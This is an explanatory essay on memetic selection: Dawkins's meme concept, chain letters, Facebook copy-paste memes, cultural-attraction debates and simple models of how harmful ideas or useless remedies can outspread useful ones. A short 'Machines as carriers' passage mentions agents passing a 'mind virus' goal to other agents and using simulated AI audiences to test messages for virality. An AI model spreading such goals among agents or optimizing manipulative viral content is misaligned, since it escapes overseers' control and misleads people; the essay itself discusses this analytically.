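# Memetic selection: why ideas evolve to spread, and how AI could speed the search for viral ones

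## What memes are and what selection on ideas means

Memetic selection is the process by which some ideas become common and others die out because people pass some on more often than others. A *meme* here is any idea, practice or phrase that people pass on by imitation or communication, such as a tune, a recipe, a rumour or a belief about the afterlife. The captioned pictures that most people now call memes are one small class. Ideas that spread well tend to accumulate, and an idea can spread well without being true or benefiting the people who hold it.

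### Dawkins's argument

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *Memes*, the last chapter of the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In 2025 he called the word's internet sense "the wrong one, but never mind", according to The Independent's *Richard Dawkins reflects on inventing the word 'meme'*. The earlier chapters had explained evolution as competition between genes, and Dawkins wanted readers to see that this explanation requires a *replicator*, which need not be DNA. He later defined a replicator, in TIME's *The Selfish Meme* (1999), as any unit that exists in copies, with occasional errors, and that has some influence on its own chances of being copied again. Evolution by selection follows wherever things are copied, the copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others. Genes meet these conditions. Dawkins claimed that tunes, catchphrases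 and beliefs meet them too, and that culture therefore evolves in its own right, much faster than genes do.

One of his examples was the song of the saddleback, a bird that lives on islands off New Zealand. P. F. Jenkins counted about nine songs in one island's population. Young males learned songs from territorial neighbours rather than inheriting them from their fathers. Occasionally a bird got a song wrong, the wrong version stayed stable for years, and in several cases younger birds learned it accurately. Jenkins therefore observed copying and variation in the field, but nothing in the account shows selection, which would mean that one song spread because of what it was like.

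Dawkins gave a better example of selection in the notes to the 1989 edition. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins's explanation is that people learn the song by ear on New Year's Eve, and the "s" and "k" sounds in "sake" can be heard even over a room full of people singing the right words. A child who is unsure of the line hears the extra words and sings them the next time. The wrong version can spread this way without anyone preferring it or gaining by singing it. This explanation is a guess, but Dawkins proposed testing the general idea by having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether it catches on.

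Dawkins listed three properties of a successful replicator:

- *Longevity* is how long copies last. Jewish religious laws have lasted for thousands of years, largely because people wrote them down.
- *Fecundity* is how many new copies appear. For a popular tune, Dawkins suggested counting the people who whistle it in the street.
- *Fidelity* is how closely new copies match old ones. A regional accent survives because children reproduce it closely enough for a stranger to tell where they grew up.

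Dawkins considered a meme's fecundity, or how readily it gets copied, much more important than how long any single copy lasts. He admitted he was on shaky ground over copying fidelity, because people nearly always reword an idea when they pass it on. He therefore defined the meme as what everyone who understands an idea has in common, so that differences in wording don't count. The anthropologist Dan Sperber disagrees, arguing that people mostly reconstruct ideas rather than copy them.

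Dawkins argued that ideas compete mainly for time and attention, because a brain can do only one or a few things at once and a newspaper has limited space. Rival versions of a gene compete for the same slot on a chromosome, which has no equivalent for ideas. The *selection environment* is the set of minds, ranking systems and rules that determine which ideas people copy. On a social media platform, it includes software that ranks posts by *engagement*, meaning measured reactions such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent.

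### Who gains when an idea spreads

In terms borrowed from epidemiology, a *carrier* (or host) of an idea is a person, institution or AI system that holds it and can pass it on. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new carriers that one carrier creates among people who do not yet hold the idea. An idea with an R above 1 is *viral*, and one with an R below 1 dies out.

In an invented example, two pieces of health advice each start with 1,000 carriers. One is sound but dull, and each carrier passes it to 0.9 new people on average. The other is worthless but alarming, and each carrier passes it to 1.2. In the tenth round of telling, the sound advice gains about 350 new carriers and the alarming advice about 6,200. The alarming advice has the higher *memetic fitness*, the rate at which an idea gains carriers relative to its rivals. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the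 advice works.

The general argument runs like this:

1. People pass on some ideas more often than others, partly because of what the ideas are like.
2. The ideas that people pass on more often become more common. Selection on ideas consists of this and nothing more.
3. Helping the carrier is one route to that success. People recommend a remedy that worked for them, and a carrier who stays alive and respected has longer to talk.
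4. Other routes exist. An idea may frighten people into repeating it, or promise a reward for repeating it, or leave its holders unwilling to listen to anything else.
5. So a feature that makes carriers worse off can still spread, as long as its overall effect on copying is positive.

An idea and the person who carries it can have opposed interests, though "interests" is shorthand here, as it is for genes. Ideas have no purposes, and a "selfish" meme is just one whose features promote its own copying. Dawkins argued that a cultural trait may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself", so a widespread custom need not benefit the people who keep it.

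His illustration was priestly celibacy. If marriage takes up time and attention that a priest could spend on his flock, celibate priests teach more, and part of what they teach is the rule of celibacy, including to boys who may become priests. The rule can then spread even though a gene for celibacy would vanish. The argument depends mostly on that assumption about marriage. The example also conflates harm to genes with harm to people, since celibacy is bad for a priest's genes but may or may not be bad for the priest. The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, notes that effective birth control also works against human genes, and few of the people who use it would call themselves its victims. The harm worth tracking is harm to people's health, money, safety or peace of mind. The *virulence* of an idea is how much it harms its carriers, and a *parasitic* idea is one that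 keeps spreading even though it leaves its carriers worse off.

Many memes are helpful or neutral. Ways of lighting and tending a fire, which Blackmore guesses were among the earliest memes, clearly helped the people who learned them. An example of a neutral meme is how to fold a sheet of paper into a Chinese junk. Dawkins learned this from his father when he was about nine and took it to school, where it spread, he wrote in TIME, at the speed of measles. His father had picked it up during a craze at the same school 25 years earlier.

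As a harmful case, Blackmore cites the European witch persecutions, which killed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. Hofhuis and Boudry studied the mass trials in the German city of Trier and asked who had gained from them. The persecutors had not profited, the trials were slow and expensive, and contemporary accounts described misery on all sides. Hofhuis and Boudry concluded that beliefs about pacts with the Devil and flights to witches' sabbats had accumulated into a form that sustained the hunts without much benefit to anybody. This makes the beliefs a serious candidate for a parasitic idea, but the argument works by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of possible beneficiaries, and the researchers did not measure how the beliefs passed from person to person.

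### Memeplexes and viruses of the mind

The beliefs about witches came as a package, as ideas often do. A *memeplex* is a set of ideas that spread better together than apart. Dawkins's example was an organised church. The threat of hell gives people a strong reason to keep the rules, belief in a god makes the threat credible, and the teaching that faith without evidence is a virtue discourages questions that might undermine both. Dawkins doubted that any priesthood had been clever enough to plan this. Selection among versions of the religion could have produced it instead. The term isn't necessarily an insult, since Blackmore also applies it to scientific theories and financial institutions.

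In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins (1991) took the comparison with parasites further, arguing that a parasitic replicator needs surroundings that copy information accurately and readily obey the instructions in it. Cells do both for DNA and computers do both for programs, which is why both can get viruses. Brains do somewhat less well, but Dawkins thought they did well enough, especially the brains of children, who have to absorb a language and a culture quickly and cannot check most of what adults tell them. He pointed to playground crazes for yo-yos and hula hoops, and to the vast majority of children who follow their parents' religion. Learning from one's parents is *vertical transmission*, which Dawkins compared to inheriting Huntington's disease, while learning from peers, teachers or media is *horizontal transmission*, as with measles.

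The evidence about parents' religion proves less than Dawkins wanted, because we cannot tell whether a belief is false, let alone harmful, just from how someone acquired it. Children also learn table manners and the belief in germs from the adults around them.

Dawkins anticipated the question of whether science is a virus too. He answered that good software spreads because people try it and recommend it, while a computer virus spreads because its code contains an instruction to copy it. Scientists likewise select ideas for testability, precision and repeatability, so an idea that spreads well among them has usually met those standards. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, objects that Dawkins underrates how much truth and logic help theories survive, and that several of his "symptoms" of infection give a belief only weak protection against criticism. The underlying disagreement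 is about how much ordinary people check an idea before they adopt it and pass it on, which neither essay measures.

### Chain letters

The simplest parasitic idea is a text that contains an instruction to copy it. In the 1980s, readers of Douglas Hofstadter's column in *Scientific American* sent in "viral sentences". Blackmore's *The Power of the Meme Meme* describes examples ranging from a bare "Copy me!" to versions with a curse for refusing or three wishes for complying, and finally full chain letters. *The 'St Jude' mind virus* (Goodenough and Dawkins, 1994) discussed a chain letter that Goodenough had received in Vermont that March. In the letter, an office worker forgets to send it on within 96 hours and loses his job, then mails 20 copies and finds a better one. Another man throws the letter away and dies nine days later.

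A letter like this can spread even if nearly every recipient throws it away. If it asks for 20 copies, and each copy reaches someone new, then R is 20 times the share of recipients who comply, so the letter spreads as long as more than one in twenty complies. Those who comply pay for the copies and postage, and get only relief from a worry that the letter created. One recipient, quoted in *Chain Letters Home Page* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 1999), estimated the cost at around $20 in stamps, envelopes and photocopying, and said the letter felt like an overdue bill from an unexpected source. She never spent the money, but she kept the letter taped to her wall for ten years or more.

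Because people kept dated copies, chain letters are also among the few memes whose evolution researchers can follow text by text. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998), which draws on more than 900 letters, found that time after time, a letter with one new feature spread so fast that its descendants replaced all similar letters in circulation within a few years. In 1979 somebody added a postscript ending "It Works", and letters descended from that copy soon displaced millions that lacked it. Some successful changes were copying errors. One turned a demand for 5 copies within 24 hours into a demand for 24 copies, which lowered the compliance needed for growth from one recipient in five to about one in twenty-four. Most successful changes began as deliberate improvements, though VanArsdale thinks their writers often did not foresee why they would work.

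The collection shows that letters with the postscript took over, but it cannot show that the postscript was the reason. A lineage might also win because an early copy reached an unusually energetic sender. People distributed billions of luck letters over the twentieth century, but their success did not last, and the most recent one VanArsdale collected dates from 2008.

### From memetics to cultural evolution

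In the 1989 notes, Dawkins wrote that he was unsure whether human culture has what it takes for Darwinian evolution. He had meant to reduce the importance given to the gene, not to found a science. Others made more ambitious claims for memes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that human consciousness is a huge complex of memes. Aaron Lynch's *Thought Contagion* (1996) catalogued ways a belief can multiply, such as by leading its holders to have more children, convert strangers or attack rival beliefs. Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999) proposed that the demands of imitation drove the growth of the human brain, and that language began as a kind of parasite on it.

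The field, by then called memetics, had its own online journal from 1997 to 2005. Bruce Edmonds wrote in the title of an article in its final volume that memetics "has failed to produce substantive results" (listed in Shalizi's *Memes, and Related Ideas about the Evolution of Culture*, 1999).

The study of how culture evolves continued without memetics. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and later Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, were building mathematical models of social learning before memetics had a journal, and the field of *cultural evolution* grew largely from their work. Boyd and Richerson reject the view that ideas are replicators and hold that culture is an adaptation that ultimately serves our genes. Blackmore replies that they demand gene-like exactness, which Dawkins never required. The argument about carriers requires that people pass on some ideas more readily than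 others, and that one person's version resemble the next person's closely enough for the difference to persist. It does not require discrete units or copying as exact as DNA's, so this dispute matters less to it than it might seem.

### Machines as carriers

Dawkins remarked in 1989 that computers would obviously come to host self-replicating patterns of information, and he was thinking of computer viruses. Language models are a different kind of host. A *language model* is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and as a chatbot it answers questions and writes on request. An *AI agent* is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, files and messages, sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. These systems meet the two requirements in "Viruses of the Mind" fairly well, since they can reproduce text accurately and are built to follow instructions.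 Researchers who study agents have borrowed the phrase *mind virus* for an idea or goal that makes agents that adopt it pass it on to others.

People can also use language models to look for messages that will spread. One model writes many versions of a message. A *simulated audience* of AI models, playing readers, voters or buyers, then scores the versions before any person sees them. Writers of chain letters could test a new line only by sending it to people.

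## How ideas are copied, and whether the copying supports evolution

Selection can make ideas better at spreading only if retelling an idea preserves its improvements. Fidelity was therefore the weak point in Dawkins's comparison with genes, because random copying errors keep turning the version that spreads best back into versions that spread less well.

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, describe the effect of errors with a simple rule. Take two versions of an idea, and let *q* be the share of people who hold the first. If a learner mistakes either version for the other with probability *u*, the share after one round of learning is

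*q*′ = (1 − 2*u*)*q* + *u*

For genes, *u* is about one in a million, so a version that starts at 80% stays near 80% for a very long time. If *u* is one in five, the share falls from 80% to 68% after one round and to 52% after five.

Suppose that people pass on one version of a joke 10% more often than the other. If one retelling in a hundred turns either version into the other, the favoured version settles at about 90% of tellings. If one retelling in five does, it settles at about 54%, so the advantage has almost no visible effect. Adaptations also have to build up over many steps. A joke with ten separate improvements keeps all ten in about 90% of retellings if each improvement has a 99% chance of surviving a retelling, but in only 11% if each has an 80% chance.

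### Reconstruction and cultural attraction

Sperber thinks the copying of ideas is usually too poor for selection to work as it does on genes. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argued that even a chain of very similar items, each caused by the last, need not involve inheritance. For example, when one person's laugh sets off another's, the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

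Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give more ordinary cases. A student whose lecturer misspells a word on the board will usually write it correctly in her notes. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but cannot observe its meaning, so she has to work out from a few examples that it covers all dogs and no cats. How closely people copy also depends on what they want. A child learning to tie her shoes does well to imitate each movement, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe from the start.

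Sperber uses *cultural attraction* to explain how traditions can last if people rebuild ideas each time. People tend to alter an idea in similar ways, so their versions drift towards certain forms, which he calls attractors. Children learning the word "red" hear it applied to many shades, but human colour vision makes some shades stand out, so learners settle on much the same typical red. Local circumstances can create attractors too, as when fishermen adapt their hooks to the fish nearby.

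Claidière and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented model of how English speakers pronounce "data". Each pronunciation is equally good at producing more of itself, but people who hear the Latin-sounding one often convert it to "day-ta", which fits English better, and rarely do the reverse. "Day-ta" rises from one utterance in a thousand to 86% after 40 rounds.

Experiments have found drift of this kind. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes one by Xu and colleagues in which the first participant learned made-up words paired with random colours. Each later participant learned the pairings the previous one had produced. Over chains of 13 people, the invented vocabularies came to divide up colours much as real languages do.

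Part of the argument about carriers still holds under attraction. A form that minds find easy need not be true, or good for the people who hold it, so attraction can also fill a population with useless ideas. But attraction is a poor explanation of the "It Works" postscript on chain letters, because thousands of people copied those two words from a letter that already had them, rather than each thinking of them independently.

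### Vague units

Critics also complain that nobody can say where one meme ends and the next begins. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould dismissed the meme as a meaningless metaphor. Blackmore lists the lack of clear units among the standard criticisms of memetics, but rejects this one.

Acerbi and Mesoudi use Cinderella to show that how faithfully an idea is copied depends on the unit one considers. Storytellers preserve the plot, in which a mistreated girl marries a prince, very well, but they change the individual sentences nearly every time. Biologists also use several definitions of the gene, depending on the problem. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, likewise treats the unit of culture as dependent on the chosen level of detail, with memes nested inside other memes.

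This seems right, but a researcher who can pick the unit after seeing the data can make almost any cultural change look like either faithful copying or reconstruction. A study therefore needs to fix its unit in advance and report how well that unit survives.

### Selection without exact copies

Henrich and Boyd reply to Sperber and his allies by granting, for the sake of argument, that ideas vary continuously, that learners make many mistakes, and that attractors are strong. They use three models to argue that selection can still work.

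In one model, beliefs about the Moon range from 0 ("a conscious being") to 1 ("a big rock"). Mixed beliefs are hard to hold on to, so each learner ends up nearer to one extreme than the person they learned from. People also learn slightly more often from those whose beliefs are closer to 1. In simulations with 200 people, beliefs quickly clustered at the two extremes, and then this slight bias moved the population to 1. Strong attractors, like the two extremes here, can therefore produce something like discrete units themselves, and weak selection can then determine which one prevails.

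Another model shows how a group can preserve an idea that its members copy badly. Each learner observes ten people, has a 20% chance of misreading each one, and adopts whichever version seems more common. If everybody starts with the same version, only about 2% of learners end up with the wrong one, because correct readings usually outnumber mistakes.

But conformity also hinders selection, because it works against anything rare. If ties are settled at random, a new version that people are 10% more likely to learn from gets stuck at about 3% under this rule, barely above the level that errors alone would produce. In Henrich and Boyd's example, a successful idea makes its holders twice as successful as everyone else. They acknowledge that selection has to be about as strong as the remaining errors, and think it often is, since innovations can spread within decades.

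The last model does without exact copies altogether. Learners all try to imitate the most skilled person in the group, say the best arrow-maker, and nobody matches them exactly. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, and copies vary around that by an amount β. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each round by

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Most learners do worse than the expert they copy, but in a large enough group someone does better by luck, and learners imitate that person next. Skill rises when the number of learners, *N*, exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is the typical shortfall and β is the spread in learners' results. If the shortfall is three times the spread, 12 learners are enough, and if it is six times the spread, the group needs 227. More random variation between learners therefore reduces the number needed, while a shared tendency to lose the same details increases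 it.

This works well for skills whose results people can see. When results are hard to judge, learners may instead copy people who seem confident or famous, and the same process would then build up whatever makes people seem that way.

The models counter the claim that selection requires replicators, but they do not establish how often real learning meets their conditions. Boyd and Richerson had never relied on exact copying. According to Henrich and Boyd, 19 of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book let traits vary continuously and allow any amount of error.

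### What remains in dispute

In *Defining and explaining culture*, Claidière and Sperber (2008) wrote that much of the disagreement with Richerson and Boyd was only apparent, and that Sperber was to blame for a good part of the misunderstanding. But they still saw the role of attraction as a real difference.

They object, as Acerbi and Mesoudi recount, that the favoured belief in the Moon model happens to sit exactly on an attractor. If a society instead most admired people with mixed beliefs about the Moon, selection would pull towards the middle, but the population would still end up at one of the extremes. Real attraction is also probabilistic, so some people escape a nearby attractor, and the result then depends on the relative strength of attraction and selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this more convincing than the claim that selection always wins. That seems right, since the original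 result needed quite special assumptions.

Claidière and colleagues go further and treat selection as a special case of attraction. In their scheme, any item can affect how common every other item becomes. Selection is the case where items mostly produce more of their own kind, and replication is the narrower case where they do so by copying. On this view, culture is Darwinian in the broad sense that today's mix of ideas depends on yesterday's, but only some of it evolves by selection.

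Acerbi and Mesoudi object that if "attraction" covers every directional change, it is just another name for cultural evolution. They would limit the term to changes that people make to an idea while learning or retelling it, which Boyd and Richerson had already modelled as *guided variation*. On this view, the two camps differ mainly in emphasis, and experiments are needed to determine how much each process matters.

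Few experiments directly compare the effect of people selecting which ideas to pass on with the effect of people changing ideas as they retell them. The only one that Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of was by Eriksson and Coultas, who used stories with more and less disgusting content. In one version, participants retold the stories from memory, and the disgusting parts survived better. In the other, they chose which stories to read and pass on but couldn't change them. Material low in disgust had vanished by the end of the chains where people chose, but some remained where people retold, which suggests that selection had the larger effect. One result about one emotion can't settle which effect is larger in general.

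There may be no general answer. In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) thinks the real obstacle to a unified Darwinian theory of culture is that cultural cases vary so much and resemble genes to different degrees. He adds in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that anyone can define "Darwinian" broadly enough to fit culture, so the useful question is whether the comparison helps.

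### Copying measured on Facebook

The best direct measurement of how ideas are copied comes from a period when Facebook users had to copy posts by hand. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento et al., 2014) studied status updates from April 2009 to October 2011, before a share button could reproduce them exactly. Users who liked a friend's post copied and pasted the text into their own status, sometimes editing it. Nearly all of these posts contained an instruction such as "copy and paste this".

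The researchers grouped similar texts into 4,087 memes, with more than 460 million copies in total. They traced each post to the most similar version that one of the user's friends had posted earlier. They counted exact matches as faithful copies and the rest as mutations.

One Facebook meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", and users copied an early form of it more than 470,000 times. The Daily Dot reported that Facebook's data team counted 121,605 variants in 1.14 million updates. Adamic and colleagues put the mutation rate at 0.11, so 89% of copies were exact. At that rate, about 31% of posts would still have their original wording after being copied ten times in succession. Later copies also inherited changes. After someone replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours", copies in that line tended to keep the new wording.

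The posts had copying, variation and inheritance, but the evidence for selection was weaker. The researchers compared the data with a neutral model called the *Yule process*, in which every copy is equally likely to be copied again, whatever it says, and a fixed share of copies mutate. The model predicts that a few variants will become very popular while most stay rare, and the data showed this pattern. In 876 memes that spread mostly between friends, the mutation rate also predicted how unequally copies were divided among variants (a correlation of −0.97).

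A variant can become hugely popular through luck and an early start, so its popularity is poor evidence that its wording helped it spread, as with the chain letters.

Some wordings seemed to help across many memes. Variants containing "paste if you agree" were on average 2.84 times as common as variants of the same meme without it. Variants built on the pattern "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who…" were copied about 11 times on average, compared with 7 for variants overall. In 102 of the 144 memes with this kind of phrasing, the person who introduced it had used it before in another meme, or had a friend who had. People apparently carried useful phrases from one meme to another, much as bacteria exchange genes.

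These comparisons are observational, so something other than the phrases may explain the differences. People who added a catchy phrase may have had more friends or edited the post at a good moment. Chance also inflates the largest advantages, because they were picked from the top of a long list. Still, luck in a single lineage is a less likely explanation when a phrase does well in dozens of separate memes.

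People with different politics also tended to post different variants. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), people who posted the health care version averaged −0.87. Those who posted "No one should be without a beer because they cannot afford one" averaged 0.22, and those whose version blamed "Obamacare" averaged 0.96. These averages include only users who stated a political affiliation that the researchers could place on the scale. Many of the changes were clearly jokes or rebuttals, not copying errors. Of the 61,979 people who posted a version that was not about health care, 93% had a friend who had posted a version about health care.

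The study gives evidence for a limited kind of evolution, in one type of post on one network. Adamic said in the University of Michigan's *Facebook memes can evolve like genes* that there were convincing parallels but "We can't claim that memes evolve exactly like genes". The 89% figure is weak evidence about human memory, because the computer's clipboard did most of the copying. Sperber could accept all of this and point out that the researchers tracked wording, while each reader still had to reconstruct the meaning.

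### Why memetics declined

Work like this came too late to prevent the decline of memetics. In *Whatever happened to memetics?*, Fog (2023) blames the decline largely on researchers taking the comparison with genes too far. They argued at length about what the unit of culture was, whether it could be divided, and how to separate the information from its physical form. They also built complicated mathematical models without finding real data to fit them. Fog considers the search for exact definitions futile, because no single formula covers a video, a music genre and a religious cult.

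He also thinks that memetics fit neither of two academic traditions. Natural scientists wanted precise units and equations, while scholars in the humanities disliked biological explanations and wanted to keep people at the centre. Some of the most insightful work appeared in popular books, which other scientists ignored because they had not been peer reviewed.

The field of cultural evolution is at least as mathematical as memetics, yet it grew, so mathematics alone can't have been why memetics declined. A more likely reason is that researchers in cultural evolution also ran experiments, did fieldwork and analysed historical records. Fog still sees value in studying culture by focusing on the memes themselves. For example, asking what hit songs have in common, rather than why people like them, directs attention to the songs instead of the listeners. He finds it paradoxical that scientists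 lost interest in memetics just as social media made it more relevant.

### Where copying is faithful enough

Folk beliefs about the Moon may change too much in retelling for selection to act on them, but printed prayers, chain letters and pasted posts are copied faithfully enough. Digital copying is often even more faithful. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that users of modern networks can share a post instead of copying and pasting it.

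Facebook's researchers noted that the share button prevents mutation, according to The Daily Dot. A post that nobody can edit cannot improve gradually through small changes, but it still competes with other posts. People or programs have to write any new versions. Machine copying is not always exact, though, because AI agents lose some of an idea's content when they retell it in their own words.

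Exact copying preserves mistakes. Fog describes a Facebook post claiming that a March with five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays comes once every 823 years, and that people who forward the message will receive money. He checked an online calendar and found within minutes that the pattern would recur in 2019 and 2024. A student taking notes might have corrected the number, but Facebook users shared the post more than a million times in one week.

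## How a harmful idea can outspread a useful one, and what limits the harm

Sharing a false claim about the calendar does people almost no harm, but other ideas cost their carriers money, damage their health or even kill them. Such harm usually slows an idea's spread, because people who feel cheated, fall ill or die stop passing it on. A harmful idea can still outspread a useful one if its carriers recruit others fast enough to replace the people who stop.

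### A simple model of spread and harm

A model borrowed from the study of epidemics shows how fast is fast enough. Let *b* be the number of people one carrier recruits per year while hardly anyone holds the idea. Let *d* be the yearly rate at which carriers drop the idea for ordinary reasons, such as losing interest, and let *h* be the extra rate of loss that comes from the harm it does. A carrier then holds the idea for 1/(*d* + *h*) years on average, so the reproduction number is

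*R* = *b*/(*d* + *h*)

For example, carriers of a useful idea with *b* = 0.2, *d* = 0.1 and *h* = 0 hold it for ten years on average and recruit two people each, so *R* is 2. Carriers of a harmful idea with *b* = 0.6, *d* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.1 hold it for only five years on average, but they recruit three times as fast, so *R* is 3.

Suppose nobody can hold both ideas, as with two incompatible diets, and anyone who drops one can then adopt either. Recruiting gets harder as uncommitted people run out. On its own, the useful idea would spread until only half the population was uncommitted, at which point each carrier would recruit exactly one replacement. The harmful idea can still grow then, because each of its carriers recruits 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 people. It grows until only a third of the population is uncommitted. Each carrier of the useful idea then recruits only 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 of a replacement,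 so the useful idea shrinks by about 3% a year and eventually disappears.

The idea with the higher *R* always wins in this model. An idea can have a high *R* because it spreads quickly or because its carriers keep it for a long time. If carriers kept the useful idea for 20 years instead of 10, its *R* would be 4, and it would displace the harmful one.

The *h* in the formula counts only harm that makes people stop carrying the idea, so it is not the same as virulence. A belief that keeps people anxious for forty years without making them doubt it is quite virulent, but its *h* is zero. Harm also has little effect on *R* if it comes after carriers have done most of their recruiting, or if it falls on other people.

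These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Researchers would have to follow carriers for years and work out which quit because of the harm and which got bored.

### Learning from parents and from other people

How much harm an idea can do also depends on whom people learn it from. In a 1986 review of Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) for The New York Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith contrasted learning from parents with imitating successful people. A trait that children pick up from their parents becomes more common, much as a gene would, if it leads people to have more children. If people instead imitate whoever is successful by some standard, whatever brings that success will spread, even if it has no effect on family size. His deliberately silly example was professors imitating the colleagues who draw the biggest lecture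 audiences.

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and then Boyd and Richerson, built mathematical models of learning from non-parents. A minimal model of this kind has one trait with two variants. Each child learns the trait from a parent with probability 1 − *m* and from an unrelated teacher with probability *m*. One variant cuts its holders' chance of becoming a parent by a fraction *s* and raises their chance of becoming a teacher by a fraction *t*. While that variant is rare, its share of the population is multiplied in each generation by

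1 − (1 − *m*)*s* + *mt*

The middle term is what the variant loses through parenthood, and the last term is what it gains through teaching. It spreads if the gain is larger, which happens when

*m* > *s*/(*s* + *t*)

Suppose a variant makes people 10% less likely to become parents and 30% more likely to become teachers. It spreads if more than a quarter of learning comes from non-parents. If it makes them only 5% more likely to become teachers, the threshold rises to two thirds. When both effects are small like this, the same condition determines whether the variant eventually replaces its rival.

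When the effects are large, the population can settle into a mixture of people who hold the idea and people who don't. Complete celibacy, as in Dawkins's example of priests, means that *s* = 1. If half of all learning comes from teachers, and celibate people are three times as likely as others to become teachers, celibacy spreads when rare but stops at a quarter of the population. At that point half the teachers are celibate, and because children get half their learning from teachers, a quarter of them learn celibacy and its share stays the same.

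In *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, Boyd and Richerson (1976) suggested celibate priesthoods as a possible case of culture working against genes. They also noted that parents pass on their genes once, at conception, but people teach for decades, so people too old to have children can still greatly influence culture. An early lesson can also affect whom a child listens to later, while genes can't affect each other's transmission in this way because they all arrive at once.

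*Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers, 1988) sets out a simple argument that sociobiologists have used against the claim that harmful ideas can outspread useful ones. If the behaviour that people learn from others tended to lower their reproductive success, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture. So learned behaviour should tend to raise reproductive success.

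This argument applies to culture as a whole but not to each custom. In Boyd and Richerson's 1976 models, learned traits must benefit genetic fitness on average, because otherwise selection would act against the genes that make culture possible. Individual traits can still be much worse for the genes than the best alternative if culture also allows useful behaviour that genes alone could not produce. For example, an ability to learn from strangers may improve fitness overall by letting people learn fire-making and toolmaking, even if it also lets them learn celibacy.

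It is unclear how much people learn from non-parents. *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes Richerson and Boyd as saying that several independent studies found transmission within the family to be "not very important". Other researchers find the evidence ambiguous. The amount surely differs between traits, such as a first language and a taste in music, so a single value of *m* for all of culture would not mean much.

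### Are falling birth rates an example?

In its chapter on conflicts between cultural and genetic evolution, Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book discusses the *demographic transition*, the shift from large families to small ones as societies modernise. Small families could spread in the way the model above describes. People who put off having children can spend longer in education and at work, which makes them more likely to reach positions where others imitate them. Their imitators then copy their small families along with the rest of their way of life.

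*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) describes this copying of prestigious people as the most cited cultural explanation. It also describes a theory by Newson and colleagues, in which people encourage their relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage others. In a community full of relatives, this weak pressure and natural selection can together keep families large. The pressure fades as migration, schools and workplaces bring in more people who are not relatives.

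Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour responds to circumstances, have a rival explanation for smaller families. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* (2021) summarises their view that people have fewer children because they see a growing trade-off between how many children they have and how much they can invest in each. As fewer children die young, parents' investment matters more. On this account, people who have small families are adjusting to new conditions and need not have copied anyone.

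One difficulty for this explanation is that families shrank while resources were growing quickly, so many parents could have afforded more children. A behavioural ecologist can reply that the cost of preparing a child for adult life grew too. The two explanations are also compatible. *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control* (Denton, Kendal and colleagues, 2023) combines education and the social spread of contraceptive use in a single model. According to *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, Fogarty and colleagues found that a trait that reduces fertility but increases survival can spread to everyone under some patterns of learning, and that the population can grow as a result.

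Even if the cultural explanation is right, the preference for small families is a poor example of a parasitic idea. Like using birth control, having fewer children can reduce the spread of the parents' genes without harming the parents, and the models don't cover the parents' health, money or happiness.

### Treatments that spread because they fail

Medicine gives a better example of harm to people, since even a non-toxic remedy can hurt someone by delaying effective treatment. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, asked how useless remedies could become popular when people tend to abandon treatments that don't help. They answered that sick people display a remedy for as long as they are sick, so a useless remedy is displayed for longer because it leaves them sick for longer.

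In the simplest model, each person falls ill once. Other sick people who see the remedy in use adopt it at a constant rate, without judging whether it works. Users stop displaying the remedy when they recover, give up on it or die, and the less it helps, the sooner they give up. The average number of converts per user is therefore the conversion rate divided by the total rate at which users stop. This has the same form as *R* = *b*/(*d* + *h*), except that the remedy now also loses carriers by curing them.

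The example in the table below uses two of the researchers' assumed values: an untreated illness lasts two months on average, and each sick user converts 12 people per year. The rates of giving up are invented for illustration, and the calculation leaves out deaths, which are rare in the model.

| Remedy | Recoveries per year | Rate of giving up per year | Converts per user while ill | Converts if each user who recovers makes three more |
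|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the length of the illness | 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Does nothing | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Doubles the length of the illness | 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

If people demonstrate a remedy only while they are ill, the harmful one does best, even though its users give up on it most readily. The order reverses in the last column, where people who recover without giving up on a remedy keep recommending it. Tanaka and colleagues likewise found that effective treatments usually do better when people keep demonstrating them after they recover. Researchers could test the model's prediction that remedies people use only when sick tend to work less well than those they also use when healthy.

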